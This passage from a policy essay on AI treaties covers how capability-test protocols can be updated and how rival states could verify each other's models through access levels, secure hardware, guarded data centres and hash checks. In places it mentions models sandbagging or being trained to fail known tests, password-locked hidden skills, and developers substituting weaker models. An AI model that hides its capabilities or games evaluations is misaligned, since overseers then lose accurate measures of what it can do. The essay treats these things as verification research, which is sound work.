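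The opt-out in SOLAS would also work badly for AI. Countries can turn substandard ships away from their ports, so a government that could opt out of a new shipping rule still has a reason to adopt it. If China kept the old hacking test after the United States adopted a harder one, China would face no similar pressure over a model it used only at home. The United States would then probably go back to the old test.

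The Montreal Protocol's double majority is more promising for a treaty with many members. It originally required a majority that represented at least half of the consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest consumers more weight. An AI treaty could similarly require the support of governments that together have most of the computing power. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but if either had more than half, it could block any change alone.

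*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers, openly gives these two governments the central role. They would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement, which other powerful states could join later. According to the draft, requiring only a few parties to approve a change makes the agreement more flexible. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist, which somebody would have to keep up to date.

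Because the draft restricts training compute, it needs no protocol for eliciting hacking skill. Its limits would still become outdated, since the drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained today with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP by then. The draft allows them to change the limits after the agreement takes effect, much as the European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold.

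The European code has a similar problem. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter called for regular reviews and updates, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. They also wanted a procedure for emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between updates, the AI Office would publish guidance on how to comply as the technology developed.

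Two years is too long between reviews of a list of specific tests. If a review had adopted FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch, the test would have been saturated for ten months by the next review. Emergency updates would then be routine. The interval seems more reasonable for general duties, such as the duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation, if the AI Office specifies the methods in guidance.

### When a technical change alters the obligation

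Raising the token budget can change which models a treaty prohibits. Suppose the annex allows 10 million tokens per attempt and a country's best model scores 44% on the hacking tasks, below the 50% threshold. A technical body then raises the budget to 40 million. If each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points, as in AISI's hypothetical example, the model now scores about 55% and crosses the threshold, even though its developer hasn't changed it.

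The country could reasonably object that it never agreed to this. It accepted a threshold of 50% at 10 million tokens, and the percentage means little without the budget. This objection is especially strong if the treaty counts only what a model has shown in a fixed test, since governments would have chosen that approach for its predictability. Under New START's wording, the country could also argue that a change affecting its right to use a model is substantive and needs ratification.

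Governments have used test conditions to define treaty limits before. In September 1997, the commission for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty produced agreements that separated permitted systems from restricted ones, partly by the speed and range of the target missiles used in tests. START II, a separate nuclear treaty, never took effect. According to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament decided in 2000 that START II could take effect only if the United States ratified the 1997 agreements.

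The counterargument is that leaving a test unchanged can also change the obligation. If the aim is to control models that can do serious damage, and users can afford more tokens every year, testing with a fixed token budget lets increasingly dangerous models through. The draft superintelligence treaty's falling compute requirement leads to the same conclusion. Each year, governments would get less of the protection they agreed to, without having voted for the change.

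The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids much of this dispute because it treats any toxic chemical that someone uses to harm people as a chemical weapon, whether or not the chemical is on its lists. The OPCW's text states that the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Novichok agents were therefore illegal weapons before they were listed in 2020. Listing them changed what governments had to declare and what inspectors could monitor.

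Every government that joined the ozone treaty agreed that a majority could tighten its limits. Cutting one limit from 3.1 to 2.8 therefore didn't have to be passed off as a technical change, even though it tightened the obligation. A substantive change to an AI test can likewise be legitimate without new ratification, as long as governments have accepted the procedure in advance. It is less certain that they would accept it, because a tighter AI threshold might force a government to give up its best military or intelligence system, whereas a tighter limit on refrigerants costs money.

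### Ways to limit the surprise

A treaty could reassure governments by capping how much its technical body can change by itself. A cap on increases in the token budget would probably be too tight. Suppose the body may double the budget once a year, but the number of tokens a fair test needs grows eightfold a year, as fast as time horizons. After two years the budget would be four times the original when it should be 64 times, so the test would have only a sixteenth of the tokens it needed.

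A cap on how much a protocol change can move scores would work better. The body could run the old and new protocols on the same ten existing models and adopt the new one if no score moved by more than, say, five points. The governments would decide on larger changes. The body could still make many useful repairs itself, such as fixing a faulty scoring program, but the cap would delay the most important corrections. When ARC Prize used a different scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose by 37 points, and a body with a five-point limit could not have adopted that scaffold without the governments.

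Governments could instead agree on a schedule of changes when they sign. The Montreal Protocol limits industrialised countries' consumption of the main CFCs to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from essential uses. An AI annex could set a budget of 10 million tokens for the first year, 40 million for the second and 160 million for the third. Each government would have consented to all three figures, and developers could plan for them. The forecast behind the schedule could be wrong, so the schedule would need a way to correct it.

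Objection periods give governments a last chance to stop a change they consider substantive. But in a treaty between two rivals, a right to object amounts to a veto, and a government would be most likely to use it when its own model was about to cross the threshold. The Novichok case suggests limiting the damage by sending a disputed change to a vote, but two governments can't outvote each other. They could agree to have testers run the new protocol alongside the old one during the objection period and report both scores. The new score would have no legal effect yet, but an objecting government would have to explain why it wanted to ignore a result that everyone had seen.

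The protocol could also expire after a year unless the parties renew it. The rule that applies after expiry would matter more than the deadline. If there were no rule, a government that disliked the treaty could escape it by refusing to renew. If every model above a certain amount of training compute counted as over the threshold until the parties agreed on a new protocol, both governments would have a reason to settle, since both have such models. Expiry with a strict fallback seems the best way to stop one side from keeping an outdated test because it benefits from it. But the deadline could also lead tired negotiators to renew a bad test on the last day.

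Drafters could also follow the chemical weapons model by putting a general standard in the treaty and the methods in annexes. A specimen might read:

> A model is over the threshold if a competent team with the money and time stated in this article could get it to solve at least half of the hacking tasks described in Annex A. Annex B lists methods the team must try. The technical body may change Annex B.

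The governments make the political choice of how much effort counts, and the technical body decides how testers should spend it. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the body adds it to Annex B. This may put a model above the threshold, but it doesn't change the obligation, because a competent team would have used the scaffold anyway. Stating the budget in money also lets testers use more tokens as prices fall. The body couldn't raise the budget itself, so the country in the earlier example would keep its say over any increase.

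A general standard with methods in an annex seems the most convincing of these approaches, but it works only if governments are willing to count capabilities that a reasonable effort would bring out. It also doesn't settle disputes about facts. The agent used on Navalny fell under the general prohibition even though it wasn't on the list, but the prohibition alone didn't establish who was responsible. Kelle reports that an OPCW visit to Russia never took place, though Russia had first proposed it. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries were still formally asking Russia for answers. Similarly, a government could accept a general standard for AI models and still insist that its own model didn't meet it.

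Past treaties offer only weak evidence about which procedure keeps rules current. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted it seven times between 1990 and 2018, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its list of chemicals for the first 23 years. The Montreal Protocol's majority voting may explain the difference, but so may the regular scientific assessments it requires, or a greater need for change.

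To gather better evidence, two or more national AI institutes could run a shared protocol for two years as a trial with no legal consequences. A joint technical panel would revise the protocol every three months and test the same models under the old and new versions each time. Each government would record whether it considered the change technical or substantive, both before and after seeing the scores.

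If governments changed their answers mainly when their own models crossed the threshold, a treaty couldn't rely on that distinction and would need a schedule or a strict fallback. If their answers stayed the same and most revisions moved few models across the threshold, a technical body with a cap would probably be enough. The institutes should also check at the end whether the revised scores were closer than the original ones to the best results anyone had obtained with each model, because an accepted procedure is little use if the test's scores still lag behind those results.

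## Whether rival states can test each other's models hard enough

In a trial between national institutes, each institute has to be able to run the same models. Allied governments can usually arrange this, but a rival state decides how much access to give to its model. A tester who is only allowed to type in questions can't fine-tune the model, even if the protocol requires it.

### What each level of access permits

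*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning or a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access opens those workings completely. A slightly finer division shows which means of elicitation each level leaves out:

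| Access | What the tester can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public service | Vary prompts, add a scaffold, repeat attempts up to the rate limit | Anything the model refuses or a filter blocks |
| Queries without safeguards | The same, without refusals | Fine-tuning, and any features the developer withholds |
| Internal signals | See how likely the model considered each answer | Changing the weights |
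| Fine-tuning through a service | Train the model on chosen examples | Control over how the training runs |
| Full weights | Use any known method | The developer's own unpublished methods |

On a public service, safeguards can hide what a model could do, and rate limits can stop testers from making enough attempts for a statistically sound result. Refusals alone changed the score on one of GPT-6 Astra's biology tests by about 27 points. Showing that a model's success rate on a task is below 1% takes about 300 straight failures, so 100 tasks would require about 30,000 attempts, which would take 150 days if the developer allowed 200 a day.

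Testers who are given a version of the model without safeguards won't face refusals, but the developer still controls the interface. Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with features that OpenAI documents for its customers. A secret government laboratory has no customers to write such documentation for, and a visiting tester who didn't know about the features would report a lower score in good faith.

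Internal signals help testers when a model comes close to an answer without giving it. Suppose a model has a 2% probability of giving the right answer to a short question. Ten ordinary attempts would probably all fail, but a tester who could read the probabilities would see that the model might succeed with more attempts.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on capability. In the hacking example, fine-tuning added 13 points. But a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service receives the tester's examples and runs the training itself. A hostile developer could train for a tenth of the agreed steps and report that fine-tuning hadn't helped.

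Testers who hold the weights control all of this themselves, and a rival can download the weights if the developer has published them. In 2025 CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and tested them on its own servers, without needing anyone's permission. Closed models are harder to test this way. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention that a state could steal a rival's model. The state could then test it thoroughly, but could hardly present the result at a treaty meeting.

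### Two secrets

A state that lets a rival test its model fears losing the weights, since it couldn't recall a stolen copy. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that weights and algorithms are more sensitive than the locations of data centres, because they directly benefit whoever obtains them. Governments might share the locations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with those of their nuclear bases.

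The testing state fears revealing its best methods because the rival can keep using them, such as a scaffold that raises its model's score on hacking tasks from 44% to 55%. The *Singapore Consensus* says some research on dangerous capabilities is in everyone's interest, since a country may want to warn others about a system that criminals could misuse. But it adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". That distinction is hard to maintain in a threshold test, because the surest way to test for a dangerous capability is to elicit it.

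Governments would therefore tend to test with methods they were willing to reveal. Suppose a tester measures a rival's model at 44% with published methods, and knows from its own models that a secret scaffold usually adds about eight points. The tester would suspect that the rival's model was over the 50% threshold, but could demonstrate this only by using the scaffold where the rival might learn from it.

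The tasks may also need to be secret, since a developer who knows them can train the model to fail them. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore recommends double-blind testing, in which the tester can't access the weights and the developer can't find out exactly which tests are run. It says the necessary infrastructure is possible, but leaves open how much access each kind of test needs.

### Hardware that runs only approved code

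One proposed remedy uses a security feature of some AI chips called Confidential Computing. As Baker and colleagues describe it, a test would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the tester encrypts the tasks.
2. Both sides read and approve the program that will run the test.
3. The chip gives the program, and nothing else, access to the weights and the tasks.
4. The chip signs the result, which shows that it came from the approved program.

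AISI has tried this on a small scale, in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

The approved program can protect the weights by releasing very little. A model with 250 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, while pass or fail results on 100 tasks take up 100 bits. But testers who see only those results can't tell whether the model ran out of tokens or lost its earlier reasoning. If they can read the transcripts, they could receive up to 5 billion tokens of text (five attempts at each task, with 10 million tokens per attempt), which a rival could use to train its own model. A sensible compromise would be for the program to look for known faults and report only how many it found.

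Approving the code in advance works for a fixed test but much less well for a determined tester, because good elicitation means trying something, seeing what went wrong and changing it. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could perhaps accommodate fine-tuning and similar work, but that specifying which code to allow and what the testers may learn would be complicated.

The hardware may also not be secure enough. Scher and Thiergart reported in November 2024 that Confidential Computing on Nvidia's H100 worked with only one chip at a time, and that Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips will resist attacks by a determined state. They note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020. The tested state can attack chips in its own data centre to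 read the tasks, and the testing state can attack chips in its own to read the weights.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Governments could rely less on the chips by putting them in a building that both sides guard. In Baker and colleagues' version, the testing state supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The tested state controls what leaves the building by restricting the cables, blocking radio signals and checking that nobody carries out a storage device.

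Inspectors working inside a trusted data centre could fine-tune the model, read transcripts and repair their scaffold. Scher and Thiergart consider this a good option for tests that need that much access. The building would be expensive, but it would need only a small cluster, whereas relying on secure chips for all verification might mean replacing millions of existing chips.

The arrangement protects the tested state's weights better than it protects the testers' methods. Baker and colleagues would let a guard whom the tested state trusts supervise the testers and confirm that their screens show only what they should. But a guard who watches the screens also sees the testers' prompts. The guard could come from a third country and report only violations, though the tested state would then have to trust that guard with its weights.

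A tester who spends 20 working days with a model will also learn and remember a good deal about how its developer built it, and searching bags won't prevent that. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating human auditors who volunteer for it, and using AI agents whose memory the parties could wipe afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments jointly build an "evaluations bot" to do the fine-tuning and repeated experiments. They rate AI systems for confidential work of this kind as moderately feasible, with one to four years of development, but warn that models capable enough may not be trustworthy. Both governments would also have to believe the bot was good at elicitation, and a state that supplied part of it would have a reason to make it slightly worse.

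### Proving that it is the right model

A thorough test doesn't measure the deployed model's capabilities if the developer supplies a weaker model for testing. To prevent this, a chip can compute and sign a hash, a short code derived from the weights and the software that runs them. Inspectors then compare the hash from the test with the hash from the deployed model, which will differ if even one weight has changed. Scher and Thiergart said this was solved in principle but not ready for use. They rated it as moderately feasible and estimated that it needed one to four years of development, a period that ends in late 2028 if counted from November 2024. The estimate may be optimistic, since Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific problems in verification were getting little or no work.

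Developers often change a model between the outside test and the release, so the hashes of the two versions won't match. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-resistant record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small change to the weights can make a large difference to a score, as fine-tuning did in the hacking example. A treaty should require another test after any further training on skills related to the threshold, even if the record shows only a small change.

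A matching hash also can't reveal a model that the state never declared. Intelligence services might notice a powerful secret model from its effects on the economy or the armed forces, but Scher and Thiergart point out that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, would be hard to detect. That is a problem for a threshold on hacking, because the government with the most to hide could use its model for a purpose that is especially hard to detect.

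### Self-tests, interviews and a neutral tester

If inspectors can't have much access, the developer could test the model itself and let them repeat part of the work. Suppose it reports results for 100 tasks and has falsified five of the results. An inspector who re-runs 20 tasks chosen at random has a 68% chance of picking at least one of those five.

These spot checks can catch a developer that lies about its results, but they can't catch weak testing. If the developer honestly reports what the model did with a poor scaffold, every re-run will match the report. Inspectors should therefore try to beat the reported results instead of repeating them. They might pick 20 tasks that the model failed and spend a week trying to get it to solve them. If it solved six, the self-test was clearly too weak. The inspectors would still need one of the secure arrangements above, but for a week instead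 of several months.

Interviews could help too, because the developer's engineers know which scaffold works best and whether anyone has privately obtained a higher score. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews as highly feasible within a year. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and a group that large would struggle to keep a false story consistent. A government could still hide the best results by sharing them with only a few carefully vetted people, and there may be fewer people to interview as AI does more of the engineering.

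Rivals might trust a neutral tester more than each other. In principle, both governments could give it their secret methods, and it could try both sets on each model and report the best score. It would then hold both countries' weights and best methods, making it one of the world's most attractive espionage targets. A new international body would also struggle to hire people as skilled as the developers' own staff. Baker and colleagues expect third parties to take longer to set up and perhaps be less effective, partly because they lack intelligence services. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

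All these arrangements address secrecy or honesty, but a test can be secure and honest and still be too weak. Scher and Thiergart regard security as a set of fairly narrow technical problems, but effective testing as a long-term scientific problem. One difficulty they list is proving that elicitation was sufficient even if the developer or the model was sandbagging. They say this "may be impossible" for sufficiently advanced systems.

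### What states do now

Governments mostly test models with the developer's consent. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Members of an international network of such institutes, which then included Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore but not China, have also held joint testing exercises. These exercises give the institutes practice in agreeing on a protocol. They are weak evidence about whether rival states could test each other's models, because Scher and Thiergart found in a 2024 review that outside testing still relied almost entirely on trusting the developer.

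Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two countries on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

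On 10 November, a week before the two leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By then the dialogue had produced this plan and an agreement to set up the incident channel, but neither would let one government run the other's models.

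Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not technical cooperation or comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. An incident threshold should be easier to agree on than a capability threshold, because once an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers, evaluators don't have to elicit that capability to show that it exists. Chris McGuire thought that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow.

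The two governments could still benefit from telling each other how to spot cut-off answers, test questions that leaked into training data, and models that cheated. This would improve their weakest tests without revealing secret scaffolds and help each side better understand the other's reported scores.

### How much access each view needs

The five views about how to count capability make very different demands on a rival:

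| View | Access to the rival's model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Queries without safeguards, through the scaffold in the annex | Proving that it is the right model |
| Reasonable effort | Fine-tuning and transcripts, for several weeks | Protecting the testers' methods as well as the weights |
| Worst-case testing | Full weights for months, with each side's best methods | Both states would have to risk their most valuable secrets |
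| Safety margin | A basic test, and more if the owner wants a smaller margin | Agreeing on the elicitation factor |
| Presumption from training compute | None, unless the owner contests the presumption | Finding undeclared training |

A fixed test is best suited to secure hardware because both sides can approve its code when they negotiate the annex. For now, rival states seem unable to do worst-case testing of each other's closed models. The argument for requiring such testing is strongest when another state might use the model, but that state is also the tester least likely to get the weights.

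The safety margin and the presumption from training compute have the advantage of giving a model's owner a reason to offer access. Under a fixed test, a reasonable-effort standard or a mild worst-case rule, a state whose model is near the threshold gains by keeping testers away, unless the treaty penalises refusal. If the model counts as over the threshold until testing shows otherwise, the state has to let testers in to escape the restrictions. Baker and colleagues mention a similar practice in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

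The parties would still need to include an elicitation factor in a safety margin, but they could estimate it from models they can expose with little risk, such as published models and retired closed ones.

A presumption based on training compute requires states to count each other's chips and check what they were used for. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters and devices that record traffic between chips. They expect that states could evade these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, though interviews and protected whistleblowing could start sooner. If a state trained a model in secret, other states could not apply the presumption to it.

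### A demonstration that would settle more than another proposal

To show that hard testing between rivals is feasible, researchers would have to measure how much the security arrangements reduce testing effort and whether the secrets stay secret. A neutral referee could prepare 20 expendable models, including some with hacking skills hidden behind a password, as in the experiments with password-locked models. One team would test each model with the full weights and no restrictions, and an equally skilled team would test the same models in the guarded data centre or on the secure hardware.

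Another team would play the hostile host and try to copy the restricted testers' methods, sabotage their fine-tuning and substitute weaker models. Some of the testers would try to smuggle out the weights. The arrangement would pass if the restricted team came within, say, three points of the unrestricted one, found the hidden skills and noticed the substitutions, and if neither side's secrets leaked. The referee should arrange about 30 substitutions, since a team that caught ten out of ten could still miss about a quarter of them in the long run.

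AISI and CAISI could run this exercise between themselves first, since allies risk less if it fails. Baker and colleagues recommend following pilots with attacks by the best available experts, possibly from intelligence agencies, before anyone mass-produces equipment. The United States and China could then repeat the exercise with one retired closed model each. Neither country would use its most secret methods, so even the unrestricted team's scores would be lower bounds on what the models can do.

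A disappointing result could still help treaty drafters. If the restricted team consistently scored eight points below the other team on the hacking tasks, drafters could set the trigger at 42% instead of 50%, then lower it further to allow for methods neither team had used. If the gap ranged from two points on one model to 30 on another, no reasonable margin would cover it, and governments would have to rely on something other than testing each other's models.
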